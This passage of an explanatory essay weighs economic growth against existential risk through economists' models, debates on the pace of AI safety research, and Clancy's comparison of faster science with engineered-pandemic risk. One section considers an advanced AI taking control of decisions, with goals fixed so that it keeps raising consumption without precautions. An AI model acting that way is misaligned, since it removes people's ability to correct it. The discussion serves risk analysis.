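Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and δ̄ partly to put the turning point around the 2050s, so that the curve would be easy to see. The simulation shows that a planner with ordinary preferences could produce such a curve, but it is not evidence that the hazard rate will start falling in that decade.

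The sacrifices are also enormous. In the long run, technology grows by 2% a year but consumption by only 0.8%, because the planner spends most of each gain on safety. Two centuries after the peak, people consume only about 8% of what they could. The planner accepts this sacrifice because they are still about seven times as rich as people today. The hazard rate also keeps falling only if growth continues, because people who stop getting richer have no reason to sacrifice more.

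If a donor's broad intervention would improve technology only temporarily, its effect on the hazard rate depends on whether the peak has passed. Before the peak, the planner still spends nothing on safety, so a temporary 10% gain raises the hazard rate by 10% while it lasts. After the peak, the same gain lowers the hazard rate by about 2%. A permanent gain lowers cumulative risk in either period, as in the ten-year leap.

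Greater concern for the future can reduce risk more than greater wealth does. Long after the peak, making people permanently 10% richer lowers the hazard rate at each date by about 2%, whereas reducing the planner's discount rate by a similar proportion lowers it by about 7%. With these values of α and β, wealth has the larger effect only if γ exceeds 3. A broad programme that made people more patient could therefore be several times as valuable as one that made them richer by the same proportion, if both were equally easy to achieve.

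### What spending on health can show

The best-known evidence for the wealth effect comes from health. Charles Jones, whose Russian roulette model appeared in the previous section, published a more detailed model in 2016 in which inventors choose between ordinary and life-saving technologies. As incomes rise, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society moves both spending and research towards medicine. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews this model alongside Aschenbrenner's earlier work and concludes that the predicted shift from growth towards safety seems consistent with data. It adds that growth in Jones's model is less valuable than safety and competes with it for researchers, but is not harmful in itself.

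People buy more medicine as they get richer, as the wealth effect predicts. This is good evidence about their preferences and supports a γ above 1. It is much weaker evidence about existential safety, because patients receive most of the benefit of their own treatment and can often see whether it works. Someone who pays to prevent an extinction-level pandemic shares the benefit with everyone alive or born later, and may never find out whether the money made a difference. Health budgets can therefore rise while spending on existential safety stays very low.

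Figures for spending on existential safety are scarce. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or about one dollar in every 700,000 of world consumption. They think this figure greatly understates what people give up for safety, because it omits the consumption they forgo when regulators block dangerous products and the money spent on preventing smaller disasters that also reduces the risk of larger ones. The share has certainly risen, since the idea that humanity might destroy itself barely existed three centuries ago. But a rise from nothing to a very small share is little evidence of whether spending will keep pace with the danger.

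### Whether sacrifices can contain the danger

Nobody has fitted the model's hazard function to data, which would be hard because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. α and β may also change over time. Safety measures might be weak today but become powerful once people have better tools, in which case using today's values of α and β would understate the chance of survival. Or they might work well against today's dangers but fail against later ones. How the hazard rate changes could also depend mainly on things the formula leaves out, such as which technologies arrive first and how stable governments are.

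In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the formula with a much wider class of hazard functions. They find that the hazard rate still falls to zero as long as consumption grows without limit, and that survival is possible if consumption grows fast enough. This answers the objection that the curve depends on one convenient formula. However, they still assume, for every function in the class, that sacrifices reduce danger at least as strongly, in proportion, as technology increases it. If the two effects are equal in the original formula, the chance of lasting survival is zero.

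David Thorstad raises a related objection in *High risk, low reward*. According to Harris's (2023) *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for a time of perils but doubts that it works. He criticizes the original version of the model, from Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), in which the hazard rate depended on how much people produced for consumption and how much for safety. Thorstad replies that the most worrying risks probably come from technology rather than consumption. For example, the risk of bioterrorism grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, whether or not they consume more.

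Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that the newer model withstands this criticism. The level of technology, A, now enters the hazard function directly, so new inventions add danger even if consumption stays the same.

Thorstad's second objection still applies after the revision. He doubts that putting more people to work on safety would be enough to control the risks. For example, present technology can reduce the asteroid threat only a little. Reducing it further would require deflection technology, which miners and armies would probably use too, and which could make a collision more likely. If much protective work is like this, the model's assumption that β is greater than α may be false.

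The available evidence suggests that at least the first safety measures are cheap. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over ten years would cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would take about 0.06% of world consumption and reduce risk by more than 5% in relative terms, which implies a β of at least 87. But people will probably adopt the cheapest measures first, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of the hundredth such programme. For AI, even the effect of the first measures is uncertain, because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of AI safety research removes.

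### Whether governments behave like the planner

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal, even for governments that discount the future at conventional rates. In the model, if β were 87 and the simulation's other values stayed the same, the planner would already be giving up about 3.5% of potential consumption, or some $2.5 trillion a year, and the hazard rate would be about 0.005% a year instead of 0.1%. These figures are rough because they extend an estimate for a small programme to a very large one. Still, governments would have to give up thousands of times more than Ord's $100 million to come close to what the planner does.

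Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy, but argue that policy does not have to be good yet. If governments will eventually weigh safety against consumption as the planner does, growth still makes that happen sooner. Slowing technology would reduce cumulative risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh this benefit.

Governments can respond to the danger and still fail to prevent catastrophe. A government that always gave up half of potential consumption would cut the hazard rate to a quarter, but with technology growing by 2% a year, the rate would return to its old level in about 70 years and keep rising. Survival therefore requires giving up a growing share of potential consumption. If governments never responded at all, the chance of catastrophe would be about 27% within a century and 93% within two. Whether governments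 give up a fixed share or nothing, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and faster growth brings it sooner.

Governments also have a reason to spend less than the planner would. The Australian Treasury lecture describes protection from extinction as a global public good, because every country benefits from it whether or not it pays. Harris notes that some countries contain about 15% of the world's population. If every country were that large and counted only the benefits to its own people, then on the simulation's numbers the hazard rate would keep rising for more than 75 years instead of 25, and the chance of lasting survival would fall from about 65% to below 25%. Faster growth would still help, because the hazard rate would still eventually fall.

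Shulman's objection about rivalry is more serious, because rivalry could stop the hazard rate from falling at all. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argues that if war and international bargaining were solved problems, people could have both very low existential risk and high consumption. If they remain unsolved, countries at any level of consumption may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered. Rival governments keep nuclear weapons because of each other, which a single world planner would have no reason to do, and growth gives all of these governments larger budgets. The wealth effect could make this worse, since richer people have more to lose from conquest.

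Currie's draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) offers one reply. In its model, teams that race to increase their consumption eventually become rich enough to stop, as the wealth effect would suggest. The outcome is still often worse than a planner would choose, but it improves when the teams trust each other or when one has a large lead. The reply is strongest where competitors race for profit. It is weaker against Shulman's case, in which a country races because it fears conquest, since becoming richer does not make its rival less threatening.

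### If AI takes control before the risk falls

The Kuznets curve takes decades to turn downwards, and someone has to keep noticing the danger and acting on it during that time. Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if an advanced AI takes over the important decisions before then. They expect the curve to hold if humans remain in charge, or if the AI is "corrigible", by which they mean that it can correct its goals as new information arrives. A corrigible AI would recognise that growth was increasing the risk and would spend more on safety, as a human planner would.

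The danger is that the AI's goals become fixed before anyone has recognised a particular side effect of growth. The AI might then continue to increase consumption without taking any precautions, even if its goals had originally matched human interests. In the version of this case that Growiec and Prettner use for their calculations, the hazard rate rises steadily as consumption grows exponentially, and extinction is certain in the long run. The expected time until extinction is

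√(π / (2εg)),

where g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the hazard. If ε is 0.001, for instance, humanity can expect to last about 177 years at 5% growth and only 72 years at 30%. With no response to the risk, growth loses the protective effect that it has under the planner.

AI could also shorten the time it takes people to become rich enough to want safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate starts to fall once potential consumption is about 65% above today's level. Reaching that point takes 25 years at 2% growth but less than two years at 30%. At the faster rate, people would have very little time to turn their new wealth into working protection, and could do so only if they still controlled the AI or it would still accept a change of course.

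## Protective work that extra resources cannot hurry

A society willing to pay for safety still has to finish the protective work in time. Extra people and money may greatly speed up the development of a dangerous technology but barely speed up the work of protecting against it.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that extra resources would help "Friendly AI" (FAI) less than unfriendly AI. Friendly AI is his term for a very capable AI whose goals remain good for humanity. He expected the long-term future to depend on whether people built Friendly AI before unfriendly AI. He thought the work on unfriendly AI was easier to divide among many groups, who could combine separate pieces and would benefit from more computing power. Friendly AI seemed to him to need a mathematical theory of how an AI could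 keep rewriting itself without its goals changing. Each insight in such a theory would build on earlier ones, so extra researchers would help less. He concluded that slower economic growth was probably good news, and said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035.

He anticipated the objection that growth would also fund more safety research, and answered that it would fund more of every other kind of AI research too, and that any extra geniuses would work on both. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to help the economy grow, which is very close to the decision facing a donor considering a broad intervention. He did not propose deliberately slowing the economy, which he thought risky and unlikely to have much effect.

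### A task that divides and a task that does not

Suppose a dangerous technology takes 100 worker-years to build and the work divides freely, so ten people need ten years. The defence requires eight insights. Each takes one researcher a year, and work on each can begin only after the previous one is finished. The table shows how different kinds of growth would affect the two projects.

| What changes | Hazard ready | Defence ready | Result |
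|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 8 | Defence two years early |
| Half as many workers | Year 20 | Year 8 | Defence twelve years early |
| Twice as many workers | Year 5 | Year 8 | Three exposed years |
| Same workers, each twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 4 | Defence one year early |

Write n for the factor by which the workforce grows and q for the factor by which each worker speeds up. The hazard is ready after 10/(nq) years and the defence after 8/q years. The defence comes first if

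8/q < 10/(nq), which simplifies to n < 1.25.

The speed of each worker, q, cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether the hazard or the protection arrives first. A workforce more than 25% larger does make the hazard arrive first. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if growth puts more people to work in parallel, rather than just letting the same people get more done.

### Whether growth adds workers or makes them faster

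The researcher Katja Grace disagreed. She argued that if the population stays about the same, economic growth means each person does more work in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, and gets further before retiring and being replaced by a beginner. Self-driving cars, for example, would give researchers more hours to think. She thought growth should therefore make research less parallel, which would help the kind of work Yudkowsky thought it would harm.

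She acknowledged that growth might speed up many activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, though she did not find this obvious. This seems likely to be at least partly true. A free hour in a self-driving car helps a mathematician, but a richer economy does not make a hard proof proportionally easier to find. Growth can also enlarge one field without a larger population, because people move into it from other work. Yudkowsky expected a wealthier planet to have more AI researchers, other things being equal.

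Real growth presumably both adds workers and makes each one faster. In the example, if the workforce were 30% larger and each member worked 54% faster, the hazard would be ready in year 5.0 and the defence in year 5.2. The hazard would now come first, but people would be exposed for only about ten weeks. Growth causes a long exposure only if it mostly adds workers or if individual researchers hardly speed up at all.

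Safety research may also be easier to divide among researchers than Yudkowsky assumed. Commenting on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, owencb pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks sequential, and that mathematicians have explored new areas quickly this way. If half of the defence in the example could be divided among workers, doubling the workforce would leave one exposed year instead of three.

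Other commenters doubted that work on dangerous AI was easier to divide among researchers than safety work. jimrandomh thought progress in computer chips was more sequential than safety research, because the chip industry already had so much money that it had probably used up the gains from adding more, whereas safety research had very little. Vaniver suspected that people tend to see their own field as sequential and other people's as easy to divide. He suggested asking whether a field would gain more from two copies of a researcher for six months or from one copy for a year. Nobody in the discussion had data on how either kind of research responds to extra staff.

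### Which premises are weak

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that the argument relied on too many claims at once. He listed five:

- The future depends mainly on whether advanced AI is friendly.
- Such AI is coming soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome turns on having a theory of stable goals.
- The main obstacle to that theory is that the work is sequential.
- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI research is.

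He gave each of these at most a 50% chance and put the chance of all five below 1%. He guessed that even if all five were true, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only about 0.002% worse. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, which he thought was much smaller than the other effects of growth.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and ignoring other routes to the same result. He reduced the argument to three claims. He gave odds between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 that the future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that safe AI involves problems that need deep insight and are hard to divide up, and at least 10 to 1 that growth affects AI work. If the claims are independent, these odds imply a probability between a half and two-thirds that all three are true.

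He called the claim about problems that are hard to divide "the main weak point", though he considered the opposite claim, that work on safe AI would be easier to divide, even weaker. He conceded that growth should have many good effects, which together might outweigh the harmful one he had described. The debate made him question his conclusion, but he did not abandon it.

Christiano's own argument for growth is that it speeds up most things people are trying to do but does not speed up ageing, disease or natural disasters. It also speeds up wars and accidents less than everything else, so fewer wars should break out before the world reaches any given level of technology. This is again the benefit of uniform acceleration, with war as the state risk, and it does not depend on any theory of how AI research works.

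He also expected better education and public discussion to help in a crisis. Someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous AI would be more likely to wait, and colleagues would be more likely to recognise a sound argument for waiting. Yudkowsky asked why faster growth would have that effect, since people would reach the same decision sooner, after fewer years of thought. Christiano's answer was close to Grace's. If everything became 1% more efficient while people aged at the same rate, each person would receive 1% more education over a lifetime. That is reasonable for knowledge that people can acquire faster, but not for lessons that come only from experience.

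Another of Christiano's objections depends on timing. A million extra knowledge workers who appeared this year and left the next would crowd the decisive AI research only if much of it were happening this year. If that research is decades away, growth affects it mostly through indirect routes such as education and politics. The objection therefore weakens as the research gets closer.

### More years for something to change

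Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave a different reason to prefer slow growth, which holds even if safety research can be divided up perfectly well. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that people currently do ten units a year on unfriendly AI and one on friendly AI. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35 years.

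Safety researchers have completed only about 100 of their 2,000 units by then in either case, so humanity loses the race at both speeds unless something changes the balance. Slow growth allows more time for such a change. If the chance of one were 2% a year, the cumulative chance would be 87% over the 100 years of slow growth and 51% over the 35 years of fast growth. Faster growth would have to raise the yearly chance to almost 6% to do equally well. Dai doubted that it would, although he too became less sure of his view during the discussion.

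Yudkowsky added that the most likely source of a change was the movement of people worried about such risks, which was growing faster than the economy. owencb considered this the strongest single argument that growth might be bad at the time. He noted that its strength depends on how much economic growth speeds up the movement. If the movement grew in proportion to the economy, slower economic growth would not help. He guessed that the effect was positive but less than proportional, and said he did not know how to measure it.

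He also thought that a richer society would generally put a larger share of its people into work with no short-term payoff, which describes AI safety better than AI. This is the wealth effect applied to researchers instead of budgets. It would shift the balance toward safety in Dai's example, which assumes that both kinds of work grow at the same rate.

### Why growth is slow

The effect of slow growth also depends on its cause. The commenter Kawoomba pointed out that research is such a small part of the economy that other influences can easily dominate it. A new cold war between China and the United States, for instance, would slow growth while speeding up research on military technologies. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for this to happen. Another commenter thought high growth with peace would be much safer than low growth with conflict. In 2020, Eli Tyre added that a stagnating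 society might become too bitter and distrustful to develop AI carefully.

Yudkowsky was much more confident about computer hardware than about the economy. Asked about a world in which chips improved by only 4% or 5% a year, he said it would have a much higher chance of survival, because its developers would have weaker machines and need better-designed programs. A slowdown confined to chips directly removes an advantage that he thought unfriendly AI had. A general recession might do the same, or it might mostly close restaurants and cut university budgets.

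Economic growth is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular programme. As the commenter roystgnr observed, different charities and policies that raise growth would probably affect safe AI differently. A donor would need to know which researchers the programme helps and whether it adds more of them or helps existing ones work faster.

### Defences that institutions must adopt

Grace's reply works best for protection that researchers can complete alone. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that protection against new threats often depends on coordinated responses from a whole society, which "move at the speed of institutional change, not technological change." His example is fire. Anyone can start one with a match, but protecting a country from fire takes safer materials, building codes, alarms and inspections. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion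 a year on fire safety.

Much protective work stays slow even when every researcher becomes more productive. Suppose the defence in the earlier example needs only two years of research, but governments then need six years to pass rules, train inspectors and install equipment. If researchers on both sides work twice as fast, the hazard is ready in year 5 and the defence in year 7. In the earlier example, where the defence consisted entirely of research, the same doubling kept it ahead.

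Institutions can do well when they learn quickly from accidents. After several de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabins. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in the past 50 years. Nielsen attributes this record to a market in which airlines and manufacturers pay heavily for crashes. Markets did much worse with asbestos and cigarettes, which took decades to harm people, and with air pollution, which harms people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Nielsen expects many dangers from superintelligent AI to resemble these cases, with harms that stay hidden for a long time and that nobody can trace to one company.

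Aviation's safety record also depended on investigating crashes and redesigning in response, which an existential catastrophe would not allow. People could still learn some of the same lessons from smaller disasters. Nielsen thinks that serious AI accidents would radically change which safety measures are politically realistic, so the speed at which institutions respond is not fixed. He gives historical examples but does not measure that speed. His examples make a lag plausible, but they do not establish the extreme case described earlier, in which progress cannot affect how quickly safety improves.

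### How much extra time is worth

If protection does lag, extra time helps only to the extent that people use it to develop protection. In Gan's model of AI development, discussed earlier in connection with pauses, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the hazard of every later AI model by e^(−S). At Gan's baseline productivity, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

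In Gan's illustrative example, safety research normally gets 5% of a company's computing power. Giving it all of the company's computing power, a twentyfold increase, makes researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast, because half of their usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. The same increase would speed up research on AI capabilities about 4.5 times. These values amount to a mild version of Yudkowsky's premise.

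Suppose a regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5% a month across three leading companies. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from the final and most capable AI model would be about 57 times that limit. Researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety. They have at most 30 months, because a longer delay would let a rival overtake.

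| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Shortest time to learn enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 months |
| 1 | 17.2 months |
| 0.57 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 34 months |
| 0.25 | 69 months |

If productivity is below 0.57, no policy can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured productivity, so a regulator would have to promise to meet both without knowing whether that is possible.

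Gan's main policy delays development by a year and spends that year entirely on safety research. The company then follows its original development schedule. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety work. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if safety research is as productive as the baseline and 8% if it is 0.69 times as productive, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive no service for 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would raise a 75% risk to about 76% because of the added state risk.

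As with the pauses described earlier, the delay has to come early. At baseline productivity and the usual level of safety effort, after about month 16 of the 18-month period, waiting another month raises risk because little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. The policy also relies on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of that knowledge became useless, safety research would have to be more productive than the baseline for the policy to stay within the limit.

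The 75% risk at full speed is the forecasters' judgement mentioned earlier, from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The paper describes its proposals as tentative. Other forecasts are lower. Gan cites one group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%.

The baseline productivity of safety research is also a judgement. The forecasters thought that strict outside assessment of AI companies would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a one-year pause with ordinary safety research and worked out how productive the research would have to be to have that effect. Because Gan built the model on the assumption that a year of research is very valuable, its results are not evidence for that assumption. They do show how much the value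 of delay depends on it.

A year of delay from slower economic growth would probably be worth less than the year in Gan's policy. The company in the model moves all its computing power to safety research during the delay, but a weak economy gives companies no reason to do that. Slower growth could also reduce how much safety researchers get done each month. If it slowed them as much as it slowed everyone else, they would have more months before dangerous AI arrived but would finish no more research.

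## Weighing faster science against engineered pandemics

Treating progress as a race between safe and dangerous AI leaves out the income and health that people lose when progress slows. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), by the economist Matt Clancy, measures this loss and the danger from new technology in the same units. Clancy was leading the innovation policy programme at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and the result affected whether his programme should try to speed up science at all.

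Clancy imagines a philanthropist who funds work to make scientific institutions more effective, such as experiments on how government agencies choose what to fund. The grants succeed, and people become healthier and richer. But the grants also bring forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons, and the resulting deaths could outweigh those benefits.

He gave a version with dates in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his example, better peer review makes science 10% faster, so after ten years it is about a year ahead. A cheap genetic engineering tool that anyone could use to start a pandemic therefore arrives in year 9 instead of year 10. If an advanced AI able to explain how to stop such pandemics arrives in year 10 regardless, the faster science has created a year of exposure.

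Funders can avoid some of this danger by choosing safer projects, and Open Philanthropy tries to do so in biology and AI. But some ways of improving science affect safe and dangerous research alike. A law that admits more skilled immigrants, for example, cannot admit only those whose research will be harmless. Clancy asked whether such broad interventions are still worth pursuing. He left out the dangers of AI itself because companies, rather than academic laboratories, drive most of its progress.

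### What a year of science is worth

Clancy estimates the value of an average year of science by comparing a world where science continues as normal with one where it stops for a year and then resumes. He is not proposing a pause, and he assumes that an extra year's worth of discoveries would be worth about the same.

In the model, a year of science does harm by bringing forward by a year the date when small groups can make engineered pathogens. Clancy calls the period after that date the time of perils, although he means only biological danger. In his main model, this period ends when something such as advanced AI or the collapse of civilisation changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. He puts the chance of this at 2% a year, regardless of scientific progress. A year of science therefore adds a year of danger, as in the earlier example where a general gain sped up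 the hazard but not the defence.

He introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born on the day the danger begins. Write d for the added chance of dying in each dangerous year and U for the welfare of a whole life. One more year of danger gives the child an extra chance d of dying. A child who dies will have no children, so two lifetimes are at risk and the cost is 2dU. The benefits of science arrive so slowly that only the grandchild receives them. If science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by a fraction x through income and y through health, the benefit is about (x + y)U. The cost and the benefit are equal when

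d = (x + y) / 2.

To estimate x, Clancy assumes that technological progress raises incomes by 1% a year, and that a year's pause in science would eventually cut this to 0.75% for one year. He bases the cut partly on patents. Inventions that draw directly on science account for about 30% of the value of new technology, and he guesses progress on them would slow by half. Another 50% draws on science indirectly, and he guesses progress there would slow by a fifth. Together, these slowdowns would reduce growth by a quarter, so a year of science makes all later incomes 0.25% higher. On his scale, a healthy year of life is worth 2 units and a 0.25% higher income adds 0.0025 units a year, so x is 0.125%.

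He calculates y from world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years annually. He attributes 56% of that rise to science, so a year of science adds about 0.19 years to an average life. As a share of life expectancy, this gain is about 0.261%, which is his value for y.

The break-even value of d is half the sum of these figures, or about 0.19% a year. If the new danger adds less than this to each person's yearly chance of dying, the year of science is worth having. The guesses about patents don't change the result much, since halving x would lower the break-even value only to 0.16%. Counting the benefit to great-grandchildren raises the break-even value to 0.26%.

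Clancy's full model covers the whole world population and includes the delays. He estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person. An engineered pathogen could cross the world in weeks, so the harm can begin long before the benefits do. In the version he prefers, health gains shrink over time and the number of births is the same in both worlds, so the model doesn't count additional people as a benefit of science. The break-even risk is then 0.13% a year, although he also gives it as 0.12%. A risk of 0.13% would mean about 10 million deaths a year, roughly the number of excess deaths covid-19 caused in 2021.

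### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Clancy's estimates of the actual danger come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting short-term events, and 80 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group. Next, superforecasters and experts joined mixed teams and tried to persuade each other. Finally, each team saw the arguments of other teams. Participants could revise their forecasts after each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

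Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Williams warns in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they do not represent the field, partly because the organisers recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk. The table gives the median forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

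| By the end of | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

To convert these figures into a person's yearly chance of dying, Clancy worked out the yearly risk of a pandemic and adjusted it for the chance that AI or another catastrophe would transform the world first. He assumed that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction would kill 20%. On these assumptions, the superforecasters' answers imply that the yearly chance of dying will rise by 0.0021% in the late 2030s, and the experts' imply a rise of 0.0385%. He chose assumptions that made the danger look worse where he could, but he acknowledges that the forecasts are too noisy to prove that participants expected such a jump.

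The experts' figure is about a third of the break-even level, and the superforecasters' is about a sixtieth. Without any new biological danger, a dollar spent on science would do as much good as giving a dollar each to 69 people who earn $50,000 a year. With the superforecasters' figure, the number falls to 68 people, and with the experts', to 48.

Even under the experts' forecasts, therefore, science keeps about 70% of its value. A programme that improved all of science could be worth even more than ordinary research spending. In the interview, Clancy gave an example with made-up numbers. If a programme costing $1 billion a year made the world's $360 billion of science spending 10% more productive, and each dollar of science were worth $70 to society, the programme would create about $2.5 trillion of value a year.

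### How extinction changes the result

A pandemic that killed everyone would also destroy any future people might have had after the dangerous period. There is much less evidence about how likely such a pandemic is. According to Williams, the organisers kept questions about extinction out of the main tournament because they feared that discussion might produce information useful to attackers. They asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, and seven of the 14 biosecurity experts completed the second survey. The experts' median estimate was a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. Much of the case against faster science therefore rests on the median of seven experts' answers to a question that the teams had not debated.

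Clancy converts these answers into yearly risks during the dangerous period and finds that the experts' figure is about 140 times the superforecasters'. The expected loss from an extra dangerous year is roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the value of humanity's future after the transformation, which he measures in years of the whole world's present welfare. In his preferred model, the experts' figures imply that the ordinary benefits of a year of science are worth about eight days of present world welfare. The benefits look small partly because they arrive decades later, when the world may have changed too much for them to count. At the experts' yearly risk of 0.0229%, the expected loss is also about eight days if the future is worth 95 years, so faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than that.

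| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of extinction per dangerous year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Ordinary benefits of a year of science | 11 days | 8 days |
| Future value above which faster science fails, preferred model | 19,000 years | 95 years |
| The same, with larger and longer-lasting health gains | 91,000 years | 472 years |

Most people would probably value the future at more than 95 years like the present one. Clancy calculates that someone who expects incomes to grow by 1% a year would reach that value even if they discounted future welfare by 1.4% a year. To meet the superforecasters' threshold of 19,000 years, the same person could discount by no more than about 0.05% a year, so Clancy regards that threshold as very hard to meet.

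Longtermists give the distant future more weight when comparing the benefits of faster science with the risk of engineered pandemics. *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* summarised an earlier version of Clancy's findings on the EA Forum. The commenter Habryka objected to its discounting the distant future at a constant rate, because a rate of 1% a year implies that people living 10,000 years ago should have preferred a slightly better meal to the existence of present civilisation. Habryka also thought that settling space could multiply the population by 100 to 10,000. At the upper end, ten years of such a future would be worth 100,000 present years.

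Other commenters defended discounting as a simple way to allow for how little anyone knows about the distant future, and pointed out that people 10,000 years ago never faced that choice. One added that Habryka's figures depend on the assumption that the future's value rises in proportion to population, which many philosophers reject. The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, later published evaluations by Hinge (2024) and Lewis (2024), followed by Clancy's response.

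Habryka's objection barely changes the thresholds in the table, because Clancy calculates them without choosing a value for the future. It does weaken Clancy's judgement that 19,000 years is a high threshold. Clancy notes that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could make the future worth more than a million years. If the future is worth Beckstead's ten billion years, the superforecasters' figures imply a loss of about 16,000 years from an extra dangerous year, compared with a benefit of 11 days. Whichever group is right about the danger, a longtermist who accepts such values can ignore the effects on income and ordinary health and consider only whether faster science raises or lowers the total chance of extinction.

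### Science that reduces the danger

In the model so far, science brings the danger forward and does nothing to reduce it. Clancy relaxes this assumption in two ways. He first supposes that better scientific institutions make the dangerous period slightly safer by improving defences or helping governments respond. He assumes that a year's worth of better science reduces the new danger by the same proportion as it reduces ordinary mortality, about 0.26%.

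This makes little difference. On the experts' figures, it raises the value of science by 6% if extinction is excluded. If extinction is included, the value of the future above which faster science does more harm than good rises from 95 years to 111.

The reduction would have to be about 2% to offset the added chance of extinction. At a 2% yearly chance of transformation, the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average, so one more year adds about 2% to the total exposure. Average science falls short of the required reduction by a factor of nearly eight. A programme that put unusual effort into vaccines or disease detection might do better, but it would no longer be purely broad.

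Clancy's other change lets science end the dangerous period. If faster science brings both the danger and its solution forward, the case resembles uniform acceleration, and people need not spend longer exposed. But if AI might remove the danger anyway, bringing the whole period forward makes people more likely to enter it before that happens. Clancy therefore expects faster science to reduce extinction risk only if the yearly chance of AI removing the danger is not too high.

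His evidence that science would find a solution is how researchers have responded to past diseases. The US National Institutes of Health spend more on diseases that kill more Americans, though no official rule requires it. Their institute for infectious diseases received large budget increases in response to AIDS in the 1980s and to fears of bioterrorism in the 2000s. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers were about covid-19, and the number of clinical trials was large even for a disease with so many potential victims.

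These examples show that researchers respond quickly to a visible threat. They are weaker evidence that the threat will end, because research spending does not guarantee protection and most of the examples involve diseases that were already killing people. However, tournament participants thought a survivable engineered pandemic was much more likely than one that killed everyone, so a survivable one is likely to come first and serve as a warning.

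The forecasts also suggest that the danger will decline. After Clancy removes the effect of transformative AI, the experts' estimate of the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic falls from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' estimate falls only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Nobody knows how much of either decline the forecasters attributed to science rather than to laws or a loss of interest in bioweapons.

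### Clancy's odds

Clancy thinks that faster science is very probably good. He gives a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, he gives a 50% chance that the danger no longer depends on new discoveries in biology, because the necessary knowledge already exists and AI will make it usable. Slowing science would then delay the benefits without delaying the danger. If the danger does depend on new discoveries, he gives a 50% chance that faster science would still reduce the risk by bringing solutions sooner. The chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk is then

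25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%.

He acknowledges that the losses in this 6% of cases could outweigh the gains in the rest, but he declines to calculate an expected value because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

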